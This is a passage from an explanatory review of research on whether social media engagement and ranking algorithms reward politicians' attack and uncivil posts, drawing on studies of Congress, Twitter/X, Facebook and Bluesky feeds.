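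Several of the researchers, the project's independent observer and officials at the journal *Science* accused Meta of overstating or mischaracterizing some findings, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in CJR's *Meta let researchers study whether it stokes polarization. The results were polarizing* (2023). Meta had put $20 million into the project. According to Stanford GSB's *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook’s Role in Driving Polarization*, it did not pay the outside academics and had no right to approve their findings. The funding is therefore a better reason to distrust Meta's summary than to distrust the papers.

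The experiments also changed the feeds of individual users and measured those users' attitudes and behaviour, not how politicians post. David Garcia of the University of Konstanz objected that polarization is "a collective phenomenon", which such tests can miss. The objection applies even more strongly to politicians' posts, because a senator has no reason to write differently when a few thousand volunteers are seeing another version of Facebook.

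The same experiments showed that Meta has a large commercial interest in ranking, since people spent far less time on Facebook and Instagram without it, as Fortune reported. In 2026 Meta was still promoting such gains to investors, telling them that its largest update yet to the ranking of Reels, its short videos, had raised Instagram sessions by 0.15%, according to TechSpot's *Meta is bragging about how its AI keeps people on Instagram*.

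Meta's account of what users want from politics has changed more than its defence of ranking. According to AOL's *Musk has turned Twitter into ‘hyper-partisan hobby horse’, says Nick Clegg*, Clegg said in 2024 that users kept asking the company to take politics out of their feeds, and that politics and current affairs made up less than 3% of the content on its services. By September 2025, Meta was promising in *Our Approach to Political Content* to treat political posts more like any others and to recommend some from accounts that users do not follow. In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), Rebecca Stimson, the company's UK policy director, stressed user choice, telling British MPs that people can switch to a chronological feed. In written evidence that April, Meta again cited the election studies, this time as an example of the access it gives to researchers.

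### Three questions that divide the two views

The two views are partly compatible. The remaining dispute is over how much the platforms contribute, which depends on three questions.

- **What do attacks earn?** Both sides expect attack posts to draw extra engagement. They disagree about whether it brings a politician anything of value, such as votes or donations, or mainly applause from people who were already loyal.
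- **What does ranking add?** If attack posts spread almost as widely in a chronological feed, demand explains most of their success. If ranking gives them much more exposure than other posts, the formula deserves a larger share of the blame.
- **Do politicians respond?** Critics expect an office to attack more after an attack does well, while the restraint argument predicts little change. Researchers have looked for such responses in several ways, including in the issues that candidates choose to post about.

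## What politicians gain from attack posts, online and in elections

Politicians get more likes, replies and shares on attack posts than on their other posts. It is less clear what else they gain. Researchers have looked for gains in public approval, followers, news coverage, donations and votes, and these do not all rise together.

### Likes and shares on a member's own posts

Between 2009 and 2022, members of the US Congress sent at least 4.7 million tweets, 2.4 million Facebook posts and 184,000 email newsletters. *Measuring Partisanship and Representation in Online Congressional Communications* (Kistner, Heseltine and colleagues, 2025) sorts them by purpose. Trained researchers classified about 43,000 messages, and software learned from those examples to classify the rest. The attack category includes any message against the other party's policies or politicians, so sober complaints about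 the president's budget count as well as insults.

Comparing the average likes on all politicians' attack posts with the average on their other posts would be misleading if famous politicians attack more often. Suppose a well-known senator gets 5,000 likes on every post, whether or not it is an attack, and an obscure representative gets 50. Each writes 100 posts, of which 50 of the senator's and 10 of the representative's are attacks. Pooled together, the attacks average 4,175 likes and the other posts about 1,818, so attacking seems to more than double a post's likes even though it adds none.

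Kistner and colleagues avoided this by comparing each post with the same member's other posts in the same two-year Congress. They measured differences in percentages, so a rise from 50 likes to 80 counts as much as one from 5,000 to 8,000. The *American Political Science Review* published the study in 2026, as Petrova (2026) reported in *Social media rewards politicians for negative partisan attacks, study finds*. In the working paper of November 2025, the engagement premiums for attacks, compared with the member's average post, were as follows:

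| | Twitter | Facebook |
|---|---|---|
| Likes | +60% | +21% |
| Retweets or shares | +80% | +86% |
| Replies or comments | +79% | +93% |

Likes rose much less than comments on Facebook, perhaps because supporters who shared the anger clicked "angry" instead. Taking a position on an issue and using strongly partisan language also brought extra engagement. Posts did worse than the member's average if they claimed credit for a law or a grant, advertised the member, described help for constituents or praised cooperation between the parties. The subject matters too. Candidates' tweets about divisive issues such as guns and abortion drew more engagement than those about the economy or health care, as Ramaswamy and Bailey (2026) found in *Does User Engagement Shape Congressional Candidates’ Issue Agendas on Twitter?*

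These premiums may reflect extra reach as well as readers' reactions. Timing may also inflate them, because members probably attack more during an impeachment or a budget fight, when their followers are likely to respond more to all their posts. A comparison across two years does not remove this effect.

Attacks also became more common, rising from roughly 5–10% of messages in the early 2010s to 15–20% by the end of 2022. The rise appeared on Twitter, on Facebook and in newsletters. Newsletters are unranked and have no public like counts, so neither ranking nor likes can directly account for the rise there. The sharpest increase came at the end of 2016, mainly from Democrats, who had just lost the presidency to Donald Trump. Republicans attacked more after Joe Biden's election. Losing power explains the timing of both increases, but not why Republicans attacked Biden's party so much more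 than they had attacked Obama's.

Kistner and colleagues also scored how strongly the wording of each message identified the sender's party. By 2021–22 the average Republican scored about 2.1 standard deviations higher than a decade earlier. A standard deviation measures how widely members differ from one another, and researchers usually call an effect of 0.2 standard deviations small. Democrats showed no clear trend on the main version of this score, though they did on an alternative version. The Republican increase was only modestly smaller within the careers of individual members, so most of it came from sitting members changing how they wrote rather than from the arrival of new, more partisan colleagues.

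### Whose approval the counts measure

Likes may give politicians the wrong idea of what the public wants. In surveys and experiments, people generally rate a hypothetical representative more highly for describing accomplishments than for attacking the other party, but attacks get more likes on social media. Kistner and colleagues call this mismatch a "social media feedback mirage". A politician who treats likes as a poll of constituents will conclude that they want attacks. Staff also have a reason to go by likes, because offices often judge them partly on engagement and new followers.

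Kistner and colleagues left open whether politicians fall for the mirage. They doubted that it was the whole explanation, since savvy politicians would be unlikely to keep up a strategy that does not help them. Offices may have a sound reason to neglect good news. *Credit Claiming and Accountability for Legislative Effectiveness* (Simas, Kistner and colleagues, 2025) reports that constituents know little about how effective their representatives are, and that effective lawmakers do no better in general elections. It suggests that voters may not believe a politician's claims of credit, or may never see them. A representative could therefore know that voters would rather hear about a new bridge, and still post an attack because hardly anyone would notice news of the bridge.

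In *Why Twitter Sometimes Rewards What Most People Disapprove of*, Heltzel and Laurin examined 6,135 tweets in which US senators either dismissed their opponents or engaged with them constructively. The dismissive tweets got more likes and retweets. But when the researchers asked 856 American adults about such tweets, they found that people, if anything, preferred the constructive ones.

Two further studies, with 323 and 261 participants, supported two explanations. The first is that people who often react to politicians' tweets are an unrepresentative minority who prefer the dismissive ones. The second is that members of the silent majority, by their own account, would also be more likely to reward a dismissive tweet, even though they disapprove of it.

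If the unusual minority were the only cause, a platform could correct the counts by getting more people to react. But if ordinary users also like posts they disapprove of, a larger and more representative crowd might produce much the same counts, because a like would be a poor measure of approval whoever gives it. However, people may be wrong when they predict their own likes, and most of these participants rarely react to politicians.

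The partisan skew among politicians' followers also appears among their own constituents. In *Inequalities in Online Representation*, McCabe, Green and colleagues (2023) compared Twitter users who followed their own member of Congress with users in the same districts who did not. The followers were generally older and more partisan, lived in wealthier areas, and were more likely to share the member's party. Replies may come from an even narrower group, because a tiny minority of very active users writes most political content (Iyer, 2025, *What a New Study Reveals About the 'Production-Consumption Gap' on Social Media*).

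### What rudeness adds

Politicians can attack an opponent's policy without insulting the opponent. In the preliminary paper *Insult Politics in the Age of Social Media*, Motte (2025) tried to isolate what politicians gain from rudeness, using about 3 million tweets that 729 members of Congress posted between June 2017 and December 2022. Software called Perspective gave each tweet a toxicity score from 0 to 1, an estimate of the share of people who would find the text rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to drive someone out of a discussion. Motte counted a tweet as toxic if it scored above 0.26, and fewer than one in twenty did.

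Motte compared tweets by the same member in the same week, so a scandal or heated vote that raised engagement all week could not distort the result. Motte also adjusted for topic, length, pictures, sentiment, emotion and sarcasm, and for whether a tweet criticised anyone and how strongly. A language model had labelled several of these features. After these adjustments, toxic tweets received about 17% more likes, or around 125 extra likes for an average tweet with 750.

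That is far below the 60% premium that Kistner and colleagues found, because they compared attacks with everything else a member posts, while Motte in effect compared rude criticism with polite criticism. The two figures also come from different measures, so one can't simply be subtracted from the other, but together they suggest that a politician can get much of the reward for attacking without insulting anyone.

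Motte's premium also depends on how rudeness is defined. It fell to about 5% when the language model classified tweets by whether they broke the norms of civil political debate, with instructions not to count respectful criticism. Both estimates were statistically distinguishable from zero, so it is more certain that incivility is rewarded than how large the reward is.

Members who were already rude gained little or nothing from toxic tweets. Motte measured each member's toxicity in the first six months of a Congress, then examined tweets from the remaining eighteen. Toxic tweets got clearly more likes for members who had started below the median, but no extra likes for those above it. An insult presumably attracts more notice from someone who rarely uses one. But Motte compared each member's tweets only with that member's other tweets, which would miss any gain that spreads over the whole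 account. A politician who had built a large following through years of insults might get many likes on every post, polite or rude, and the comparison would then show no gain from toxicity.

Toxic tweets against individuals received about 21% more likes than non-toxic tweets, while those against policies or social groups received about 5–6% more, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Members' behaviour broadly matched these rewards, as they aimed 63% of their targeted toxic tweets at individuals.

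### A week of extra support

Motte then looked for an effect on votes. The Nationscape survey interviewed about 6,250 Americans a week between July 2019 and February 2021 and asked which party's candidate they preferred for the House of Representatives. For each representative, Motte identified "toxic spikes", days when the average toxicity of their tweets was in the top 1% for that representative. Motte compared constituents who happened to be interviewed in the week before a spike with those interviewed in the week after.

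The comparison covered 6,117 people in 197 districts, all interviewed after their state's primary and before the November 2020 election. Each person was interviewed only once, so the method works only if the two groups were alike in other respects. They were similar in age, education, party and other recorded traits.

Support for the representative, which averaged about 52%, was 2.4 percentage points higher in the week after a toxic spike. It rose on the day of the spike or the day after, stayed up for seven or eight days and then fell back. Weak supporters became 5.4 points more likely to back the representative, while strong opponents became 2.9 points less likely, though the estimate for opponents was less certain. Support among independents and weak opponents did not clearly change.

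The gain came mostly from undecided voters choosing a side. Among respondents who didn't prefer the opponent, support for the representative rose by 3.6 points relative to being undecided. The opponent gained the same amount relative to being undecided. There was no clear sign of voters switching sides. Toxic spikes apparently pushed undecided voters toward the party they already leaned to, and the representative came out slightly ahead, presumably because the sample contained more supporters than opponents.

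To check whether the result was due to chance, Motte replaced the real spike dates with random ones and repeated the analysis 1,000 times. Only one of these placebo tests produced a rise larger than 2.4 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the tests cannot rule out events that both provoke a representative and rally voters, such as a fight over a factory closure, because these would coincide with the real spike and not with the random dates.

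Other checks partly address this problem. The result was similar after Motte accounted for anything that affected a whole party on a given day, such as a statement by Trump. Support did not change after days when a representative's tweets were unusually emotional, ironic or popular. If dramatic news explained the result, support would probably have risen after some of those days too. A local event that prompted insults in particular could still explain the result.

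The effect also looks large for one day of tweets. Most social media users do not follow their representatives. If one constituent in five saw or heard about the insults, support among those people would have to rise by 12 points to lift the district average by 2.4. Motte found the increase mainly among people who got political news only from social media, and none among those who relied on television. This fits the proposed cause, but it means that an even smaller group would have had to change their minds. When Motte defined spikes with the language model's labels instead, the increase shrank to 0.9 points and was no longer significant at the 5% level, so the size of the effect is harder to believe than its direction.

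Toxic posts brought a larger increase in likes for members with safe seats, while members who had won narrowly seemed to gain more voter support after a toxic spike. This complicates the argument that competitive elections discourage attacks. In Motte's data, members in close races were less toxic than colleagues in safe seats, even though they seemed to have more to gain with voters. Perhaps they knew that frequent insults would lose their effect, or feared a downside that a two-week comparison could not detect.

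### Followers lost after uncivil days

Attack posts may make people stop wanting to listen to the politicians who write them. In *Incivility Diminishes Interest in What Politicians Have to Say*, Feinberg and Frimer (2022) compared the incivility of Trump's and Biden's tweets each day with the number of new followers their accounts gained the next day. They measured incivility with the same Perspective scores as Motte.

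| | New followers after a very civil day | New followers after a very uncivil day |
|---|---|---|
| Trump, June 2015 to January 2021 | about 43,000 | about 16,000 |
| Biden, from his presidential campaign to June 2021 | about 45,000 | about 11,000 |

These figures are estimates from a statistical model, not averages of actual days. Feinberg and Frimer calculated that Trump gained about 6.4 million fewer followers than he would have if he had been as civil as Obama. His following still grew from roughly 3 million to 89 million.

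To support a causal interpretation, the researchers showed that incivility on one day predicted fewer new followers the next, even after controlling for follower gains on the first day. That order of events doesn't prove that incivility caused the smaller gains. As they acknowledged, bad news could make a president both ruder and less attractive to new followers. Trump's follower gains also depended on elections and the presidency, and two presidents are a poor guide to ordinary representatives.

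Their experiment provides stronger evidence of cause. They showed 1,479 Americans five tweets by five politicians from one party, either in their original uncivil form or with the insults removed and the message kept. After each tweet, participants chose between hearing more from that politician and hearing from a different member of the same party. Those who read the insults chose to hear more from the same politician 1.59 times out of five on average, compared with 1.89 for those who read the cleaned-up tweets. The effect was small, about 0.17 standard deviations, but the researchers found no clear sign that it was weaker when participants shared the politician's party.

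A further experiment, using speeches, suggested why. Incivility attracted attention, but it also provoked moral disapproval, which reduced interest more than the attention raised it. A politician who looks only at likes can easily confuse attention with interest, because an insult may draw clicks from followers while deterring other people from following the account. However, the experiment measured a stated choice about speeches, and people may behave differently while scrolling through a feed.

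### Coverage, money and votes across Congress

Some members of Congress specialise in personal attacks. In *Entrepreneurs of conflict*, Jacob, Lelkes and Westwood (2026) call these members "conflict entrepreneurs" and examine what they gain. The researchers classified 2.2 million statements from the 2023–24 Congress, including posts on X, press releases, newsletters and speeches in the chamber. They counted a statement as a personal attack only if it attacked someone's character, motives or intellect. They did not count harsh criticism of a policy, so the category is much narrower than the attacks Kistner and colleagues studied.

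Personal attacks were rare. About 65% of members used them in fewer than 1% of their statements, and another 6% never did. A few devoted more than 20% of their posts or press releases to them. Republicans used them more often than Democrats, though most members of both parties seldom did. Personal attacks made up 1.8% of posts on X, 1.1% of press releases and 0.5% of floor speeches. Pew found no such gap between Facebook and press releases in 2015–16, though it measured angry disagreement, a broader category. Politicians may save personal attacks for X, or platforms may have changed since.

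The conflict entrepreneurs got attention on cable news. The 25 members who attacked most were mentioned more often than the 75 who attacked least combined. A member who made personal attacks in 5% of their statements got about as much coverage as one who critically debated policy in 45%. On X, posts with personal attacks averaged 2,369 likes, against 760 for posts with critical debate. The comparison of likes pools all members, so it has the same weakness as the invented example of the senator and the representative. Members who are already well known may also feel freer to insult people, or cable channels may mention them for other reasons.

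The attention did not come with more money or votes. Members who made many personal attacks raised about as much in donations as other members, both within their states and from outside. They won by larger margins because they tended to represent safer districts, and the advantage disappeared once Jacob and colleagues accounted for each district's usual partisan lean. Frequent attackers in the House also received fewer seats on prestigious committees.

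An important weakness of the evidence on votes is that it compares 2022 election results with statements from 2023 and 2024, which could not have affected those results. The comparison is informative only if members who insulted people in 2023–24 had done much the same before the election. Even then, it would not show how those members would have done with a milder style. It gives no sign of a large electoral payoff, but it cannot rule out a modest one.

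Whether attack posts bring in donations is also disputed. Kistner and colleagues cite several studies in which donors rewarded negative or partisan language. Motte, using another study's estimate of how likes turn into small donations, put the return at 57 cents per toxic tweet and considered it economically meaningful. That seems doubtful, because the average member in that dataset wrote about 4,100 tweets in five and a half years. If one in twenty had been toxic, the extra likes would have brought in less than $120. Any substantial financial reward must come another way, such as through fundraising emails to people who admire a politician's combative reputation.

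Conflict entrepreneurs don't simply reflect the voters who elected them, either. Jacob and colleagues used 140,000 interviews to estimate out-group animosity, the hostility people feel toward the other party, in every congressional district. Members from the most hostile districts did not make more personal attacks than others. Members who make personal attacks may be speaking mainly to activists and donors around the country, whom a district average would not capture, or they may overestimate how extreme their own voters are.

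Which party gains more also depends on the kind of provocation. Lin (2025) reports in *Sharing false information online boosts visibility for Republican legislators, study finds* that US state legislators could raise or lower their visibility in tense political periods by posting unverified claims or uncivil language, and that the boost from false claims went to Republicans. In Congress, toxicity seems to have worked better for Democrats. *Liberals and conservatives share information differently on social media*, a study of retweets, found that liberal users shared toxic tweets much more than conservative users did, and that Democrats' most toxic tweets about Republicans spread furthest. Republican and Democratic offices may therefore learn different posting habits from their engagement counts.

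### How an attack can pay now and cost later

These findings conflict less than they seem to, partly because the gains and losses come from different people. Followers who enjoy an attack show their approval within hours, but when someone dislikes it and decides not to follow the account, nothing under the post shows it. Strong opponents were never going to vote for the politician, who therefore loses little by making them more hostile, even if politics becomes more bitter.

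A rise in support that disappears after a week helps a politician only if voting takes place during that week. Motte's result is therefore compatible with no electoral advantage across a whole Congress. A short-lived gain would also make insults most useful just before an election, and Jacob and colleagues found that personal attacks rose from about 0.2% of statements in the quietest week to 5.5% in the run-up to voting. But campaigns are more hostile for many other reasons, so this does not show that politicians were timing their insults to get that gain.

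Slower follower growth could eventually cancel the extra likes that uncivil posts get. Suppose two politicians start with equal audiences, and their likes rise in proportion to their followers. The civil one starts at 1,000 likes per post and gains 3% more followers each month. The uncivil one starts at 1,170 likes, 17% more, as in Motte's main estimate, but gains only 2% more followers each month. With these invented growth rates, the civil politician would get more likes per post after about 16 months.

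| | Likes per post, civil account | Likes per post, uncivil account |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1,000 | 1,170 |
| After 12 months | 1,426 | 1,484 |
| After 24 months | 2,033 | 1,882 |

The civil account overtakes the uncivil one after about 16 months. It does so sooner if the reward for rudeness shrinks as rudeness becomes habitual, as Motte's results suggest. It may never do so if incivility has little lasting effect on follower growth, a possibility that the evidence from two presidents doesn't rule out.

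Staff running the uncivil account would struggle to notice the loss. Their follower total would still be rising, and any polite post they tried would go to the same followers as the rude ones and get fewer likes.

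## What the ranking algorithm adds to a chronological feed

Politicians' attack posts may get extra likes because readers enjoy attacks or because the ranking algorithm shows those posts to more people. Researchers can't separate these effects using like counts alone, so they have compared a person's ranked feed with the chronological feed that person could have seen, or moved volunteers from one type of feed to the other.

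These comparisons are meant to show whether the ranking promotes hostile political posts and whether seeing those posts changes readers' opinions. The ranking could promote the posts without changing opinions, and a politician who wants an audience would still gain from the extra exposure.

### Two feeds for the same Twitter user

The most direct evidence on hostile posts comes from *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023), published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025. In February 2023, a few months after Musk bought Twitter, the researchers recruited 806 American users through a website for online piecework. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets in each person's ranked feed, covering the page so that nobody could read them early. The researchers also fetched the ten newest tweets from the accounts each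 person followed.

Participants then read both sets, mixed in random order. For each tweet, they judged whether it was political and what emotions its author expressed. If it was political, they also judged whether the author showed out-group animosity. Comparing the two feeds for the same person removes the effect of whom people follow, since someone who follows twenty combative politicians would see plenty of attacks in either feed.

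| | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Political tweets expressing anger | 52% | 62% |
| Political tweets expressing out-group animosity | 38% | 46% |
| Political tweets from the reader's own side | 48% | 50% |
| Political tweets from the other side | 11% | 16% |

Even without ranking, 38% of the political tweets were hostile, which supports the view that readers' own choices account for much of the hostility they see. Ranking raised that share to 46%, a factor of 1.21, and cut the share of political tweets without animosity from 62% to 54%, a factor of 0.87. The ratio of these factors is 1.39, so the ranking favoured hostile political tweets over the rest by about 39%. This figure is only a rough guide to what a politician would gain from an attack, because it counts places among the first ten tweets, not actual views, and includes tweets from all kinds of accounts.

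The ranking also showed people more tweets from the other political side, contrary to the common belief that algorithms hide opposing views. These tweets rose from 11% to 16% of political tweets, while the share from the reader's own side changed much less.

Milli and colleagues also asked participants, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see others like it. Participants rated the ranked feed 0.06 standard deviations higher than the chronological feed overall, but rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. Both differences are small, but they count against the argument that ranking merely gives people the politics they want, at least if people's stated preferences reflect what they want.

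Readers may misjudge the tone of a tweet, especially one from the other party, but the results were in the same direction when the researchers had GPT-4, a language model, label the same tweets. The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's overall user base. Participants also had to consider every tweet in turn, whereas people usually scroll past many.

### Sorting the same tweets by what readers say they want

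Milli and colleagues also constructed a feed from each participant's stated preferences. They scored each of the roughly twenty tweets shown to a participant as 1 if the participant wanted to see such tweets, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not. The ten highest-scoring tweets made up the new feed, with ties broken at random. Compared with Twitter's ranking, this feed contained less anger, less partisanship and less out-group animosity.

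Nearly all of that improvement came from showing readers fewer tweets by their political opponents. The new feed had less hostility toward the reader's own party, but about as much toward the opposing party as before. People had mostly objected to attacks on their own side, so a feed built on their answers could become an echo chamber.

Such a feed would change politicians' incentives less than the lower overall hostility suggests. A Democratic senator's attack on Republicans would reach fewer Republicans but lose little exposure among Democrats, who make up most of the senator's followers, so the senator would still have a reason to write it.

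When two tweets had the same score, the researchers chose the one without out-group animosity instead of picking at random. This made hostile tweets much rarer, and the feed no longer tilted further toward the reader's own side. Ties were common because the scale had only three main values, so the rule could affect many choices. It is uncertain how well this would work on a real platform, because the researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, and Twitter's engagement-based ranking had picked about half of them. A platform could search a far larger pool, which might include more civil tweets from the other side.

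### Facebook, Bluesky and X

Facebook's ranking seems to have favoured uncivil content too, although it reduced political content overall. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta moved some consenting users to a chronological feed and compared them with users who kept the default ranking. *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, reports how the content changed. The chronological figures below are calculated from the percentage changes in that report.

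| Share of the average Facebook feed | Default ranking | Chronological feed |
|---|---|---|
| Uncivil posts | 3.2% | about 1.8% |
| Political posts | 13.5% | about 15.6% |
| Posts from untrustworthy sources | 2.6% | about 4.4% |

On Facebook, uncivil posts took up about 75% more of the ranked feed than of the chronological one. A politician there may therefore have lost reach by posting about politics and regained some of it by being rude. But the uncivil posts included quarrels unrelated to politics, so the table cannot show how much reach politicians regained this way. On Instagram, uncivil posts were no rarer in the chronological feed than in the ranked one.

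A more recent experiment tested engagement-based ranking on Bluesky, a smaller network whose open design lets outsiders build their own feeds. Researchers assigned 2,000 partisan users to different feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 US election (Northwestern University, 2026). Moral outrage and political content were roughly 37% more common in an engagement-based feed than in a chronological one before the election, and nearly 80% more common after it, according to Northwestern IPR's *A Detox for Social Media*. The researchers wrote this ranking themselves to resemble those of X and Meta. They therefore knew exactly what it rewarded, which nobody outside X or Meta can know about the companies' own systems, but those systems may behave differently.

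On X, the ranking favoured activists over journalists. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) collected the first 100 posts in both feeds from several hundred American users in the summer of 2023. They then used a language model to sort the posts and accounts by type.

| Share of posts | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
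| News outlets | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| Entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |
| Official accounts | 4.8% | 5.1% |
| Conservative content | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal content | 32.0% | 33.0% |

Official accounts, presumably the category closest to politicians' own, appeared about equally often in the ranked and chronological feeds. X's ranking seems to have given them no general advantage, though it may have favoured some of their posts over others. The ranking boosted conservative content more than liberal content among Democrats, Republicans and independents. Gauthier and colleagues note that an earlier study found that Twitter's ranking favoured right-wing content well before Musk's takeover, so his ownership alone cannot explain the tilt.

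Posts in the ranked feed averaged 13,212 likes, against 2,781 in the chronological one. The ranking picks posts that are already popular, including many by celebrities whom the reader does not follow, so the gap does not mean that ranking multiplied a typical post's likes nearly fivefold.

### Posts that clash with the reader's values

If the ranking promotes political tweets that readers say they don't want, one reason may be that readers reply to them. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, August 2026) reports a study of 715 American X users in the autumn of 2024. The study found that people often replied to posts at odds with their values, and it also examined how the ranking treated those posts.

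Participants filled in a standard questionnaire covering 19 values, such as tolerance, tradition and hedonism. The researchers scored the values expressed in each person's Following feed, which shows only posts from accounts they follow, and in their For You feed, which X ranks. Posts from followed accounts generally matched the participant's values, but the posts X was more likely to promote tended to clash with them.

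In their own article, carried by Stuff, the researchers say the cause was not simply that people followed accounts they disagreed with. People engaged with plenty of posts that matched their values as well as with objectionable ones. Replies were the exception, and although they were rare, X weighted them much more heavily than likes, so a few angry replies could outweigh many likes in deciding what someone saw next. A summary in Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* goes further and says that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, but the researchers' account supports that only for replies.

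The mismatch was more than four times as large for Democrats as for Republicans. The researchers attribute this to Democrats objecting more strongly to the posts they reply to. Epstein told 404 Media that another possible explanation is that X simply contains more right-wing posts.

The values that X promoted suggest another explanation for the difference between the parties. X was most likely to amplify posts about upholding tradition, following rules and keeping society safe, and most likely to demote posts about caring for people or protecting nature. If Republicans on average care more about the first group of values, a feed that favoured conservative posts for any reason would clash more with Democrats' values, even if no one replied. A year earlier, Gauthier and colleagues found that X's feed favoured conservative posts. Epstein and colleagues observed feeds without changing them, so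 they could not test what would happen if replies counted for less. The reply mechanism is plausible, especially since X's former head of product has said the reply predictor was the largest source of ragebait, but it may not account for the whole difference between the parties.

If the mechanism works as described, a politician can gain reach from opponents as well as supporters. A Republican representative's insult to Democrats would spread among Democrats partly because they argue with it. A post can also clash with someone's values without being an attack.

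### How active partisans lift extreme news

A minority of users can also change what others see by reacting more often. In *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026) built a small news site to study this. Each participant saw ten articles about the same event, two from each of five groups of outlets ranging from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing. Participants clicked on one article and then said whether they would like or share it on social media.

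In a first test with 432 Americans, the articles appeared in random order. People were about 9% more likely to click on an article than on an otherwise equal one just below it, and they preferred outlets that shared their views. After clicking, about half of the participants with strongly left- or right-wing views said they would like or share the article, compared with 30–40% of moderates and centrists.

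A second test, in 2025 or later, used 1,534 participants, and each person's actions changed the order for the next. Every click added to an article's popularity according to this rule:

popularity gained = (1 + η) × (1 − λ)

Here η (eta) is the bonus for a like or share, and it is zero if the reader only clicks. λ (lambda) sets how far each political group's list ignores readers from other groups. It doesn't affect the list for the reader's own group, where the gain is 1 + η. The researchers compared two settings. In the neutral one, η and λ were both zero, so everyone shared one list and only clicks mattered. In the other, η was 100 and λ was 1, so a like or share counted as 100 extra clicks and the left, centre and right each had a separate list.

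Suppose 60 readers click on a centrist article and 30% of them like it, while 40 readers click on an extreme article and half of them like it. The centrist article leads 60 to 40 on clicks alone. With the bonus of 100 points per like, it scores 60 + 18 × 100 = 1,860 and the extreme article scores 40 + 20 × 100 = 2,040. The extreme article now ranks higher even though fewer people clicked on it, and its higher position then brings it more clicks.

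The experiment produced a similar shift. In the neutral setting, centrist articles ranked 2.4 out of ten on average. On the right's separate list they fell to 5.5, and strongly right-wing articles rose from 7.7 to 3.2. Left- and right-leaning participants both clicked about 20% more on the most extreme articles from their own side, mostly in place of centrist news. Centrist participants did not significantly change what they clicked on. Active partisans therefore moved extreme content up the list for their own side, including its moderates, but not for everyone.

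Because the researchers changed both settings together, the experiment can't show how much of the shift came from rewarding likes and shares. Their simulations suggest that separating the lists mattered more. The combination is realistic because platforms usually do both, but a bonus of 100 clicks is very large, and participants only said what they would like or share. "Extreme" here also refers to the outlet's politics, so an article from an extreme outlet may be polite, and a centrist politician may be rude.

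### A chronological feed on Facebook and Instagram

Hostile posts can affect readers at once. In the Twitter study by Milli and colleagues, participants felt worse about the other side after reading political tweets from the ranked feed than after reading political tweets from the chronological feed, by 0.17 standard deviations, and slightly better about their own side. But they answered immediately after reading each tweet, so these feelings may have faded by the next day.

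*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), by Andrew Guess and colleagues, reports on one of the Meta experiments, which tested for more lasting effects. The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020. On Facebook, the chronological feed showed people less uncivil content and more posts from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. It produced no significant change in affective polarization, in how far people disagreed about issues or in what they knew about politics.

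Two other experiments from the same project had similar results. Removing reshared posts from people's feeds cut political news by more than half and posts from untrustworthy sources by about 31%. Participants knew less about the news as a result, but their political attitudes did not measurably change. Showing people fewer posts from like-minded sources did not affect their attitudes either.

Participants in the chronological group saw different posts, and fewer of them. They spent about a fifth less time on the platforms than those who kept the ranked feed (37% more than the average American user, compared with 73% more). Neither change altered their attitudes. Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, who led the academic side of the project, suggested through NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics that three months may have been too short, or that people had too many other sources of information.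 They also noted that the platforms had existed for years before the experiment began.

### The dispute over Facebook's emergency changes

Facebook also changed the ranked feed during the study. Around the election, it introduced temporary emergency changes that it called "break-glass" measures. One risk they addressed was the "Stop the Steal" campaign, which falsely claimed that the election had been stolen from Trump, according to Annenberg School for Communication's *A New Study Uncovers How Information Spread on Facebook*.

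Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, counted 63 such changes and objected that Guess and colleagues had not reported them. Using separate data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues calculated that untrustworthy outlets' share of all news views on Facebook fell by about 24% between early November 2020 and early March 2021. The default feed in the experiment may therefore have shown much less untrustworthy news than Facebook's usual feed.

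This matters most for the finding that a chronological feed increased untrustworthy content. If the emergency measures lowered such content in the default feed by 24% throughout the experiment, it would have made up about 3.4% of the feed under the ordinary ranking instead of 2.6%, still less than the chronological feed's 4.4%. By this rough estimate, the ordinary ranking reduced untrustworthy content about half as much as the experiment suggested. The true correction could be larger or smaller, because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently and the drop that Bagchi and colleagues measured covered little more than half of the experiment.

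The dispute bears less on hostility. If the emergency measures also reduced incivility in the ranked feed, the usual ranked feed would have been even more uncivil relative to the chronological one. The lack of any change in attitudes would then be less reassuring, because the experiment would have compared the chronological feed with an unusually mild version of Facebook. But Bagchi and colleagues did not measure incivility or attitudes, and they said only that the emergency measures might explain some of the other results.

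Researchers have also argued about the independence of academic collaborations with industry. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* criticises what it calls industry control over such collaborations, and says that none of the original papers explicitly mentioned the emergency changes. González-Bailón and Lazer (2025), two members of the Meta project, had already rejected similar criticism in *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*. They strongly disagreed that the academics had given their industry partners control over how to code the data. The two sides are closer on whether the emergency measures mattered. Lazer told Northeastern University that the measures "had pretty dramatic effects", but that Facebook had changed so many things at once that nobody could say which had worked.

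### Switching X's ranking on and off

The Meta experiments could only test removing the ranking from people who had used it for years. On X, researchers could test both removing and adding it, because in 2023 users could choose between the ranked For You feed and the chronological Following feed. About 24% of Gauthier and colleagues' participants were already using the Following feed.

Without X's involvement, the researchers randomly assigned each participant to one feed or the other, paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks, and surveyed 4,965 of them at the end. Among the 1,206 who had started on the chronological feed, they compared those who switched to the ranked feed with those who stayed. They made the reverse comparison among the 3,759 who had started on the ranked feed.

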